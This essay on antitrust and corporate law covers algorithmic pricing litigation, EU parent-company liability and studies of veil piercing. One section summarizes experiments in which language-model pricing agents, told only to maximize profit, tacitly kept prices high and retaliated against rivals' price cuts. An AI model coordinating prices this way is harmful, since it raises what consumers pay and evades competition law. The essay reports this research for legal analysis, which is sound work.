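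Mondaq's *EU Court Considers Antitrust Liability for Failing to React* explains that the Advocate General, the court's adviser, connected the agencies on the basis that each knew the others had received the notice and could expect them to follow the cap. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had much the same knowledge. Software that imposes a cap gives each agency more assurance about the others, because an agency that does nothing complies automatically.

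### Plus factors

American plaintiffs must allege more than parallel conduct even to start a case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that this conduct alone was not enough, because each company might have had its own reasons for staying out. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable.

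Courts call the additional evidence "plus factors". The Third Circuit lists three main types: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be against a firm's interests if it were competing, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or exchanges of confidential information. The first two are weak evidence in a market with few sellers. Each petrol station has a motive to keep prices high, and it may decline to cut them simply because it expects the other to match the cut. Information exchange is stronger evidence, because a firm that competes independently rarely has a good reason to give rivals its current prices.

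### Pricing software in court

Software can connect competitors the way a human intermediary does. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A court approved the settlements in October 2026.

The US government and several states brought their own case in 2024. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* summarizes their claim that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords and discouraged them from setting rents independently. In November 2025 the government proposed a settlement that would let RealPage train its models only on data at least 12 months old. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* adds that the settlement would bar RealPage from giving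 customers rental data for any area smaller than a state. The settlement includes no penalty or finding of wrongdoing. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to continue its claims.

These terms make the software less useful for coordination but do not settle whether the landlords had agreed on anything. Two appeals courts have come closer to answering that kind of question in cases about hotel software from the company Cendyn.

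The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned Las Vegas hotels that had started using Cendyn's software at different times between 2004 and 2014. Cendyn advertised that customers accepted 90 percent of its recommendations. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices. The court rejected this argument because the licences did not restrict how the hotels competed. The guests also had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in its recommendations to another. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

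In July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a case about Atlantic City hotels' use of the same software to proceed. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the court the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. These guests did claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the judges read their complaint to say that the software combined the hotels' confidential data. The complaint also alleged that hotels needed special permission to override a recommendation and that Cendyn scored them on how often they did so.

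The complaint also included evidence that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. That was surprising for casinos, which can profit from filling cheap rooms with gamblers. The court could think of no explanation except collusion. That conclusion seems too strong, since higher costs or a change in the kind of guests after the pandemic could also have raised prices. But at this stage the guests who sued only had to show that an agreement was plausible, whereas the Wood Pulp judgment concerned what counts as proof.

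The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the plaintiffs made different claims. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the trial judge in the Atlantic City case read the same complaint as the appeals court and found no clear allegation that the hotels' data were pooled. Customers usually cannot see how the software works until a court orders the vendor to disclose it. The appeals court therefore did not require the guests to explain this in detail, but they will need evidence later.

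California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs bring a claim without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law applies only to housing. It restricts software that collects data, such as rents, from several landlords and uses them to recommend rents or lease terms, whether or not the data are confidential. This reduces the need to prove that landlords shared confidential data, but the law may also restrict software that only analyses public listings.

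### Language models that learn to keep prices high

All of these cases involve a common partner or some other channel between competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests what happens without any such channel. In the experiment, two simulated firms each had their own pricing agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the agents set prices for 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It could leave written plans for its next turn but could not message the other agent. Nobody told it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

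If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to produce, which leads to these profits per period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price of 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
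| Both charge the monopoly price of 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First firm cuts its price to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

When two firms both charge the monopoly price, either can gain 7.5 in one period by undercutting the other. If the rival responds by permanently dropping to the competitive price, and the first firm does the same, each earns 11.4 less in every later period than it did at the monopoly price. A patient firm that expects this response will keep charging the monopoly price.

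Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agents to maximize long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first repeated that profit was important, while the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level under both sets, but prices were much higher under the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

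The researchers also looked at why the agents avoided price cuts. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such statements affect what a model does, the researchers returned to early points in the experiment, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue. It then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to lower their prices for several periods after a competitor's cut and raise them after an increase, which is how firms can sustain high prices without an agreement.

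The main runs used a model from 2023, but the results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing quantities of several products, instead of prices, divided the market between them, again without instructions to do so. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to increase profits. The agents then coordinated more stably, and the revised instructions still worked in new settings. A company that tunes its software for profit could therefore strengthen collusion without intending to.

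Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents raised prices by 22 percent and three by 36 percent, but four raised them by only 11 percent and five by 3 percent. Agents that gave most weight to immediate profit priced competitively. Coordination also failed when a language model competed with an agent that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method. Fish and colleagues found that their own results survived some differences between the agents, so the outcome probably depends on which kinds of agent compete. The markets in all these studies are much simpler than real ones, where new sellers can enter and customers may bargain.

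### When there is no communication to find

If two companies used such agents today, a test based on communication might well miss them. The agents react only to prices that anyone can see, and the Suiker Unie judgment lets companies adapt to their rivals. Without contact between the companies, an authority cannot use the presumption from T-Mobile. Under the Wood Pulp test, the companies could plausibly reply that each agent was maximizing its own company's profit. A US case would also lack an exchange of secrets, and it would lack a shared hub unless the software vendor connected the companies.

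Looking for a suspicious instruction would not help much, since a manager could innocently ask for high long-run profits. The agents' written plans might be better evidence, but fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the sentences in the main experiment mentioned price wars, and a company could stop storing the plans. Fish and colleagues quote an American enforcement official who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". This warning gives companies a reason to test their software, but it does not make parallel pricing illegal.

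An authority could instead test the agent itself. It could run the same agent with and without a competitor's price cut, and measure whether the agent retaliates and for how long. Investigators cannot rerun a human manager's decisions in this way. Deciding which responses to prohibit would be difficult, because a firm that matches a competitor's lower price may be competing normally. A rule against any response to price cuts could discourage the cuts that competition law is meant to encourage.

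A court could at least order a remedy that makes little sense for a human manager, such as changing the agent's instructions or replacing the agent. The experiments suggest that rewording the instructions alone may not be enough, since agents that were reminded that lower prices sell more units still charged more than the competitive price.

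## Parent companies and subsidiaries as one undertaking in EU competition law

Collusion takes at least two independent firms, so competition authorities have to decide which companies count as one. The EU's competition rules apply to "undertakings". In *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), the leading case on corporate groups, the Court of Justice defined an undertaking as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form. An undertaking is an economic unit, which may consist of several people or companies.

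A group can benefit from this definition, as the pen maker Parker did in the Viho case of 1996. Parker owned all the shares in its European sales subsidiaries and told them not to sell across borders. Independent distributors who agreed to divide the market this way would very probably have broken Article 101, the treaty's ban on collusion. But *One undertaking, multiple entities*, a thesis on group liability, explains that the subsidiaries had no autonomy, so the court saw only an internal division of tasks. Article 102, which bans abuse of a dominant position, can still apply because it does not require a second firm.

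The same definition exposes a parent company to fines when its subsidiary joins a cartel, because the law attributes the infringement to the whole unit. Only a legal person can be fined, so the European Commission chooses one or more companies in the unit to fine. It can hold them jointly and severally liable, which means it can collect the full amount from any of them. National courts decide how the companies divide the fine.

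### How Akzo Nobel became liable

When the Commission first fined a parent for its subsidiaries' conduct, in the Dyestuffs cases, it had evidence that the parent, the British company ICI, had ordered them to raise prices. Kalintiri (2018), in *Revisiting Parental Liability in EU Competition Law*, describes the parent in such cases as the "mastermind" of the infringement. She argues that the courts later stopped requiring any link between the parent and the infringement, and that the Akzo case was the turning point.

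Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, made choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. In 2004 the Commission fined five of the group's companies €20.99 million for their part in a cartel that had ended in 1998. One of the five was the parent at the top of the group, which had not taken part itself but owned all the shares in the other four, directly or indirectly. It argued that its subsidiaries largely set their own commercial policy. The court rejected its appeal in five steps:

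1. The competition rules apply to undertakings, and one undertaking may contain several companies.
2. An undertaking that breaks the rules must answer for the infringement.
3. A parent and its subsidiary form one undertaking if the subsidiary essentially follows the parent's instructions instead of deciding its own conduct on the market.
4. A parent that owns all the shares can exercise decisive influence over the subsidiary, and the law presumes that it does.
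5. Unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acts independently, the Commission can make it pay without showing that it was involved in the infringement.

Akzo Nobel challenged the presumption that a parent company influences the conduct of a subsidiary it fully owns. It argued that an earlier judgment required evidence of actual influence besides full ownership, but the court read that judgment differently. Akzo Nobel also argued that only influence over commercial policy, such as prices and distribution, should count. The court held that all economic, organizational and legal links between the companies matter, so a parent cannot rebut the presumption just by showing that its subsidiary sets its own prices.

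The presumption saves the Commission a great deal of work because full ownership, according to an OECD paper, is easy to verify. Evidence of who really makes the decisions is mostly in the group's own files, so the Commission argues that the parent should have to produce it. The courts have since applied the presumption to parents that own almost all the shares, without fixing an exact percentage.

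### How rarely parents rebut the presumption

Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General in the Akzo case, suggested that a parent might succeed if it is an investment company that behaves like a pure financial investor, if it holds the shares only briefly, or if the law prevents it from using its control. A parent would presumably need board minutes, budgets and correspondence to support such a claim.

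Kalintiri found that no parent had rebutted the presumption. Ysewyn (2018), in *Parental liability in EU cartel enforcement*, found the same for parents with 100 percent ownership. The gas producer Air Liquide did escape liability for a wholly owned subsidiary, as Chilling Competition's blog post *There´s always a first time* (2011) reports, but it won because the Commission had not given sufficient reasons for its decision. The General Court, the EU's lower court, therefore did not have to find that the subsidiary was independent. Kalintiri lists five judgments of this kind.

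A foundation called Portielje came closer to rebutting the presumption. It held almost all the shares in Gosselin, a removals company, on behalf of a family. In 2011 the General Court found that Portielje had succeeded, partly because its board had not formally met until after the infringement ended. The Court of Justice reversed this in 2013. It held that a lack of formal decisions did not prove a lack of influence, and some of the same people sat on both boards.

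Most parents probably do direct the companies they wholly own, so rebuttals should be rare even under a fair test. These counts therefore do not show how often the presumption is wrong. The kinds of evidence that failed are more informative. Kalintiri reports that the courts dismissed arguments that a parent had tried to prevent the infringement, or had even told its subsidiary not to take part. Such an instruction might hurt the parent's case, since it suggests that the parent gives orders.

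### What the group's turnover does to the fine

A fine may not exceed 10 percent of the undertaking's total turnover in the previous business year. Akzo Nobel's group had a turnover of €13 billion, so the cap was €1.3 billion. The companies complained that the €20.99 million fine was more than 10 percent of one subsidiary's turnover, but it was about 0.16 percent of the whole group's.

The cap limits the fine but does not determine it. Under its 2006 guidelines, the Commission starts with a percentage of the sales that the cartel affected, multiplies it by the number of years, and adds a further percentage of one year's sales. Suppose a subsidiary makes €60 million of such sales a year for five years, and the Commission sets both percentages at 20. The fine before the cap is

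(0.20 × 60 × 5) + (0.20 × 60) = €72 million.

| | Subsidiary alone | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €200 million | €13 billion |
| Cap | €20 million | €1.3 billion |
| Fine after the cap | €20 million | €72 million |

Treating the group as one undertaking therefore adds €52 million to the fine, and the parent must pay if the subsidiary cannot.

*The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?* (2018), a dissertation, reports that the Commission's fines rose from €500 million in 1990–1994 to nearly €8 billion in 2010–2014, and identifies the single-unit doctrine as a central cause. Other changes must have contributed too, since the Commission had begun to offer immunity or lower fines to cartel members who confessed, which brought it more cases.

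### All the votes without all the capital

In July 2005 a fund belonging to the bank Goldman Sachs bought Prysmian, an Italian company in the power cables cartel. Other investors soon took part of the capital, leaving Goldman with between 84.4 and 91.1 percent until Prysmian listed its shares in May 2007, but Goldman kept all the votes during that time. Simmons & Simmons' *Parental liability of investment funds for cartel practices* (2021) puts Prysmian's fine at about €105 million. Goldman was jointly liable for about €37 million of it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The ECJ expands the presumption of decisive influence*.

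The Court of Justice (2021) upheld Goldman's liability, applying the presumption because a parent with all the votes can direct a subsidiary as fully as a sole owner can. Otherwise, dual-class shares could let a parent keep full voting control without facing the presumption. Goldman also argued that it had been a pure financial investor. According to an article in the National Law Review, the General Court required the parent to prove this, rather than treating such investors as a separate category in which the Commission would have to prove influence.

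After the listing, Goldman held less than half of the shares and the presumption no longer applied. The Commission relied instead on evidence such as Goldman's power over board appointments and the regular reports it received. According to Macfarlanes' *When does an investor exercise decisive influence over a portfolio company*, the court accepted that a parent with less than 50 percent can still have decisive influence. In another case, the judges held Toshiba liable for a joint venture in which it owned 35.5 percent, because it had unusually strong veto rights.

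An owner therefore gains little by selling a fifth of a subsidiary to outsiders. The Commission could no longer presume decisive influence, but it could try to prove it, and a majority shareholder usually does exercise such influence. The investor who faces a 30 percent cap owns 40 percent of one of her helpers. The presumption would not apply to her either, but she and that company could be a single undertaking if the Commission proved that she directed its business.

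### Successors, subsidiaries and holding companies

Cartel victims can claim damages in national courts, where company law varies by country. In Skanska (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law determines who must pay, using the same concept of an undertaking as for fines. Three companies had bought members of a Finnish asphalt cartel, taken over their businesses and dissolved them. When the city of Vantaa sued, the companies liable under Finnish law no longer existed. The court held the buyers liable because they had continued the cartel members' businesses. Otherwise, a company could avoid paying damages by reorganizing.

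So far, parent companies had mainly been held liable for their subsidiaries' infringements, rather than the reverse. Kalintiri had objected in 2018 that if being one undertaking was really the reason for liability, subsidiaries should also be liable for their parents' infringements. The Court of Justice's *The victim of an infringement of EU competition law* (2021) announced a ruling that accepted this consequence for damages. In that case, Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two trucks from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler between 1997 and 1999. The Commission later found that Daimler itself had taken part in a cartel, and Sumal sued the subsidiary.

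A victim must prove more than that the companies belong to the same group. Stibbe's *Landmark ECJ ruling* explains that the subsidiary's business must have a specific link to the infringement, for example because both concern the same products. A subsidiary that sold Daimler's trucks could meet this condition, while one that only sold home insurance presumably could not. Pérez-Llorca's *The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the criteria* (2026) adds that one parent may belong to several economic units, depending on the activity. Ownership alone therefore does not show where an undertaking ends.

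Later rulings dealt with where victims can sue. EU rules let a claimant sue several defendants in the courts of one defendant's home country if the claims are closely connected. In February 2025 the court held that a Greek brewery could use this rule to sue Heineken in the Netherlands together with Heineken's Greek subsidiary, which had abused a dominant position. Mondaq's *EU's top court rules that a parent company can be sued* reports that decisive influence creates a close enough connection, but that the parent must have a chance to refute the presumption.

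In April 2026 the court went further in a case that Gulf electricity companies had brought over the power cables cartel. One defendant was Draka Holding, a Dutch Prysmian group company that the Commission's decision had not named. EAPIL's *CJEU on Article 8(1) Brussels I bis in Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) explains that "serious indications" that such a company belongs to the undertaking are enough for a court to hear the case, but they do not settle whether the company has to pay.

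Greenberg Traurig's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Jurisdiction Rules for Competition Damages Claims* describes how the court combined its Sumal and Akzo rulings for the first time. The reasoning in Sumal makes an operating subsidiary liable, and the presumption from Akzo then extends that liability to the holding company above it. In principle, a company that only holds shares could therefore owe damages for a cartel that neither it nor its subsidiary joined.

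The court does not always treat a group as a single unit. EAPIL contrasts the 2026 ruling with two in which the court refused to. In one, the Hungarian oil company MOL could not sue at home over losses its foreign subsidiaries had suffered. In the other, a Spanish claimant could not serve court papers on Volvo by delivering them to its Spanish subsidiary. A group may therefore count as one unit when victims choose where to sue it, but not when it chooses where to bring its own claims.

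### A defence in American law

American courts mostly treat single-entity status as a defence. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube*, a jury found that the steel company Copperweld had conspired with its wholly owned subsidiary against a new competitor. The US Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1984 by five votes to three, ruling that a parent cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. It reasoned that the two companies had the same interests and that Copperweld could have run the business as an internal division, so choosing a subsidiary instead should not change the result.

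*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) limited this defence. The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through a joint company, which gave Reebok an exclusive licence to make caps. American Needle, a cap maker that lost its own licence, sued. The league argued that it was a single entity, but the justices unanimously disagreed. Each team owned its trademarks and could compete with the others to license them, so the joint licence replaced separate decisions with a common one. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to assess the licence's effects on competition, without deciding whether it was illegal.

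An American parent is not liable for its subsidiary's cartel merely because the two count as a single entity in this sense. A plaintiff generally has to show that the parent took part, or persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil. An American group can therefore answer a charge of internal conspiracy by claiming to be one firm, yet still claim to be several when it is sued for damages. König's *Boundaries of the Firm and the Reach of Competition Law* calls the EU doctrine an important exception to limited liability. But American law has other deterrents, including triple damages and prison sentences, so its narrower rule on parent liability does not prove that it deters cartels less.

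### Can parents be at fault for what they did not do?

Critics say the EU doctrine punishes parent companies without fault. The Court of Justice replied in the Akzo case that the liability is not strict, because the parent belongs to the economic unit that committed the infringement. Kalintiri finds this unconvincing because, in her view, the concept of an undertaking identifies which companies might be liable but gives no reason why a particular one should pay. The Commission does not fine every company in a group, so it must have some other reason for choosing which ones to fine.

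A better reply is that parents can supervise their subsidiaries, since they appoint the managers, set the targets and can inspect the accounts. Kokott argued that a parent "pulls the strings" and so cannot simply shift responsibility to its subsidiaries, according to Mondaq (2009). If only the subsidiary were liable, a group could also put risky business in a company with few assets and keep the profits elsewhere.

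The supervision rationale justifies holding most controlling parents responsible, but it is hard to reconcile with the courts' refusal to consider how well a parent supervised. Kalintiri would instead base liability on a failure to be vigilant, so that each parent would be liable for its own conduct. But every group would soon produce a compliance manual that looked good on paper, and the Commission would have to determine which ones were effective. Under the present rule only results count, so parents have a reason to use whatever methods actually prevent cartels.

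This argument from incentives is stronger for damages, which compensate victims, than for fines, which also punish. It is weakest when a parent forbade the cartel and its subsidiary disobeyed. The EU could still hold such a parent liable for damages but reduce its fine if the parent proved that it had seriously tried to prevent the infringement.

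## Piercing the corporate veil and how predictable it is

EU competition law presumes that a parent directs a subsidiary it fully owns. American law on ordinary debts presumes the opposite, and limited liability protects the shareholders unless a creditor persuades a court to pierce the corporate veil and make them pay.

Judges developed veil piercing case by case, and most state legislatures have left it to them. It is almost purely a standard, since no percentage of shares triggers it. Researchers have analysed thousands of the resulting decisions, so it is a good case for studying how predictable such a standard is.

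### Domination plus fraud or injustice

The usual American test requires that the shareholder both dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own and used it to commit fraud or some other injustice. Suppose a builder owns all of a company that owes a supplier $200,000 and has $10,000 left. She makes every decision, but that cannot be enough, because almost every owner of a one-person company does the same. The supplier has a much better case if she also paid her own mortgage from the company's account, or led him to think that she would pay the bill herself.

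Courts sometimes apply a similar test to sister companies. In *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc.*, a South Carolina court required evidence of fraud or fundamental unfairness as well as intertwined operations. Earlier cases in the state had allowed courts to treat companies as one merely because the lines between their activities were blurred.

Judges use long lists of factors to decide whether the test is met. One checklist from 1978 has 31. Typical factors include too little capital, missing records, mixed bank accounts, inactive officers, and a failure to hold meetings. Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, point out that some courts count a failure to pay dividends in favour of piercing, while others count the payment of dividends. Either can be a bad sign, because an owner may drain a company through dividends or take its money in less visible ways, but no owner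 can avoid both factors.

Other factors have little to do with the creditor's loss. Macey and Mitts compare piercing over missed board meetings to holding someone liable for not wearing a tie. They make an exception for records so poor that nobody can tell which assets belong to the company. Hodge and Sachs (2008) describe the complaint that courts rely on conclusory terms and reason backwards from the result they want. For example, a court may call a company its owner's "alter ego" without explaining why.

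Texas has tried to make the test more precise. In 1986 a Texas court allowed piercing for "constructive fraud", which requires no dishonest intent. The legislature then tightened the rules for contract claims, and since 1989 a creditor with such a claim has had to show that the shareholder used the company to commit actual fraud, primarily for his own direct benefit. Failure to observe corporate formalities is no longer a ground for piercing. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a dispute over a $29 million investment in which the court dismissed the piercing claim under this law but let a separate fraud claim go ahead.

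Few legislatures have gone this far. Thompson (1991) suggests in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* that investors and their lawyers would plan around more specific rules. For instance, state laws already limit the dividends a company may pay, but courts still need to pierce the veil when owners leave their companies with few assets.

### Evasion and concealment in English law

English law is much narrower. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources Ltd* (2013), a divorce court had awarded Yasmin Prest £17.5 million, and she wanted part of it as houses owned by companies her husband controlled. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption distinguished two ways people misuse companies. In a concealment case, someone uses a company to hide who is really acting or who really owns something. A court can establish the facts without disregarding the company. In an evasion case, someone already under a legal obligation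 or restriction deliberately uses a company to defeat it. A court may pierce the veil only in evasion cases.

The man who transferred his property to a new company in 1962 to avoid handing it over to the buyer was clearly practising evasion. The court found no evasion by Michael Prest, who had put the houses into companies long before his marriage broke down, so it refused to pierce the veil. His wife got the houses anyway, because the judges inferred from the evidence that the companies held them on trust for him. Some of the judges doubted that every future case would fit one of Sumption's two categories.

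The distinction would matter to the investor who faces a 30 percent cap. If her friend is only a nominee, a court can find that his shares are hers without piercing a corporate veil. Her sister's shares are harder to attribute to her, because kinship alone does not make the sister a nominee. A court would probably not pierce the veil of the company in which she has a 40 percent stake if it existed before the cap and does other business. It would be more likely to pierce the veil of a new company if she had moved shares there the same afternoon a regulator ordered her to sell them.

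Dignam and Oh (2018), in *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, examined 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014. They found that courts rarely pierced the corporate veil and had recently become less willing to do so, but that claims of crime, fraud or deception were strongly linked to success. Their data end soon after *Prest*, so they provide little evidence of its effect.

### Counting reported decisions

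Thompson's study was the first large count of American cases. He collected 1,583 decisions up to 1985 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 40 percent of them. They pierced it in half of the cases about companies with a single shareholder, 35 percent of those about private companies with more than three, and none of the nine about public companies. Thompson's explanation is that limited liability is more useful to public companies, because few people would buy shares on a stock exchange if they could lose more than they paid.

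He also recorded the reasons that courts gave.

| Reason mentioned | Cases | Share in which the court pierced the veil |
|---|---|---|
| The company was its owner's "alter ego" | 181 | 96 percent |
| Misrepresentation | 169 | 94 percent |
| Too little capital | 120 | 73 percent |
| Missed formalities | 151 | 67 percent |
| Domination and control | 551 | 57 percent |

The first row is almost no help in predicting outcomes, because judges call a company an alter ego once they have decided to pierce the veil. Misrepresentation is more informative because it describes something the owner did. The last row fits the two-part test, since domination was common but often not enough to pierce the veil.

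Researchers at Wake Forest University continued the count. Hodge and Sachs applied Thompson's method to cases from 1986 to 1995, and McPherson and Raja (2010) again examined how often courts pierce the veil and which factors they consider. Two other studies found quite different rates, according to FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*. John Matheson found a rate of 32 percent for 1990 to April 2008, while Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) found a rate of 49 percent across 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006. The periods overlap, so a change in the law probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Each researcher also had to decide which cases to include and how to classify them.

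These percentages don't measure a typical owner's chance of losing her protection, because the counts leave out companies that paid their debts, creditors who never sued and disputes that ended without a published decision.

### Contract and tort

Thompson's most surprising result was that courts pierced the veil in 42 percent of contract claims but only 31 percent of claims for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligent injury. Most scholars had expected tort victims to succeed more often because they have no chance to protect themselves in advance. A supplier who sells on credit to a small company can check its finances, charge more or ask the owner for a personal guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by the company's van can do none of these things beforehand.

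Courts pierce the veil more often in contract cases than in tort cases partly because owners mislead people they do business with. Courts mentioned misrepresentation in 107 of the contract cases and pierced the veil in 98 of those. Without misrepresentation cases, the rates fall to 34 percent for contract and 27 percent for tort, and the gap narrows from 11 percentage points to 7. Thompson attributes much of the rest to the way courts reason. They start from limited liability and look for a reason to depart from it, but the accepted reasons, such as misleading a creditor or ignoring formalities, developed in contract disputes. Accident victims can seldom point to any of these reasons, even though the case for protecting the owner is weaker in accident cases.

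Later studies did not confirm the pattern. *Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) reports that Hodge and Sachs found success rates of 31 percent for contract claims and 36 percent for tort claims. Oh treated fraud as a separate category and found that fraud claims succeeded most often, followed by tort and then contract. On these results, courts favour creditors who had no chance to protect themselves, as the theory predicts.

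Macey and Mitts object that Oh probably got a different result because he moved many of Thompson's contract cases into the fraud category. This is plausible, but it may not fully explain the difference, because in Thompson's own figures courts still pierced more often in contract cases than in tort cases when he left out misrepresentation. The safest conclusion is that deception greatly improves a creditor's chances, while the difference between contract and tort depends on the sample and on who classifies the cases. The division is also artificial at the start of a lawsuit, since nearly 19 percent of the cases Boyd and Hoffman studied contained both contract and tort claims.

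### What published opinions leave out

Boyd and Hoffman's more basic objection to all of these counts is that trial judges explain very few of their decisions in writing. In an earlier study of 5,736 actions by federal trial judges, Hoffman and two colleagues found only 178 with an opinion, about 3 percent. Those 178 are unlikely to be typical, because judges seldom write opinions on early questions, such as what documents a shareholder must hand over, and may be more likely to write one when they depart from precedent and fear an appeal.

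Settlement distorts the sample further. Suppose the law were perfectly clear, and owners were liable if they had improperly taken money out of the company and not otherwise. Owners would settle when the bank records plainly showed such payments, and creditors would give up when the records plainly showed none. Only cases with ambiguous records would reach judgment, and creditors might win about half of them. Someone who read only those judgments could easily conclude that the outcomes were random.

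Thompson was aware of this problem but thought it was limited. He argued that the law was uncertain enough for many different cases to reach court, and that the rate of piercing had stayed between 39 and 41 percent in each decade from the 1960s to the 1980s. The second point is weak, because settlement could keep the rate steady even if the law changed. When courts become stricter with owners, more owners settle, and the cases that remain are again the close ones.

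### What the court dockets show

To avoid relying on judicial opinions, Boyd and Hoffman used court dockets, which record every filing and order, to follow 690 federal cases from the start. The cases were filed between 2000 and 2005, and in each one someone asked to pierce the veil. Two thirds settled.

Creditors won about 85 percent of the veil-piercing motions that judges decided, excluding cases where the defendant failed to respond. Most of these wins only allowed the claim to continue, for example by defeating a motion to dismiss. Boyd and Hoffman suggest that plaintiffs got some value from the claim in nearly 78 percent of cases. That figure is generous because it counts every settlement reached while the claim was still open, even if the parties gave the claim no weight. The terms of the settlements are mostly secret.

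Creditors were much more likely to win against small companies. A creditor had a predicted chance of about 80 percent of winning a motion on veil piercing against a company with fewer than 300 employees, but below 20 percent against one with more than 2,100. Boyd and Hoffman think judges see a very small company as a mere extension of its owner. Another possibility is that judges see less need to reach the shareholders of large companies because those companies can usually pay their own debts. The estimates for large companies are rough, because more than half of the companies whose size was known had ten employees or fewer.

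Boyd and Hoffman found that plaintiffs in the trial courts did better before conservative judges than before liberal ones. A plaintiff's predicted chance of winning a motion was about 95 percent before the most conservative judges and under 50 percent before the most liberal. For the outcome of the whole case, the chances were about 30 and 15 percent, and that difference could more easily be due to chance. The judge's sex and race had no detectable effect. Boyd and Hoffman had expected liberal judges to be more sympathetic to creditors, as an earlier study of federal appeals courts had found. In that study, Democratic appointees voted for the plaintiff in 41 percent of veil-piercing cases, compared with 27 percent for Republican appointees.

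Boyd and Hoffman could only speculate that conservative judges pay more attention to commercial cases. The pattern reverses between trial and appeal, so it is poor evidence that one political side dislikes limited liability. But if the pattern is real, the result depends partly on which judge gets the case, and no list of factors includes that.

In the docket data, complaints that a company had too little capital raised the chance of winning a motion by about 14 percentage points. Calling the company a "shell" or a "facade" was associated with drops of 39 and 53 points, respectively. By contrast, in the opinions Thompson studied, courts that used the label "dummy" pierced the veil 90 percent of the time. Judges often use such words once they are convinced, but a creditor who has to rely on them at the start probably lacks better evidence.

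Even with all this information, Boyd and Hoffman could barely predict who would win. Their statistical model reduced prediction errors by 22 percent for individual motions but by only 2 percent for whole cases. That could mean the law is unpredictable, or that the predictable cases had already settled. A docket study cannot separate these two explanations, even though it can follow disputes that leave no judicial opinion. This one also left out cases that stayed in state courts, where the sums at stake may be smaller.

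### "Rare, severe, and unprincipled"

In 1985 the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared veil piercing to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Some critics want to get rid of it. Courts have almost universally extended it to limited liability companies, a newer and less formal type of business than the corporation, but *Abolishing LLC Veil Piercing* (Bainbridge, 2005) argues that they should instead ask only whether an owner did something for which he should be directly liable. The Texas court did much the same when it dismissed the piercing claim and kept the fraud claim.

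Macey and Mitts reply that the results make sense even though the reasoning often does not. They argue that courts pierce the veil for three purposes. The first is to carry out a statute, such as an environmental law that an owner could otherwise avoid through a subsidiary. The second is to hold owners liable for obtaining credit by misleading people, even if their conduct falls short of legal fraud. The third is to treat creditors fairly when a company goes bankrupt. For example, in a 1942 case, the chain Tip Top Tailors ran one of its eight stores through a subsidiary but managed it just like the others. When both companies failed, the court pooled their assets because most creditors had apparently not known or cared which company they were dealing with.

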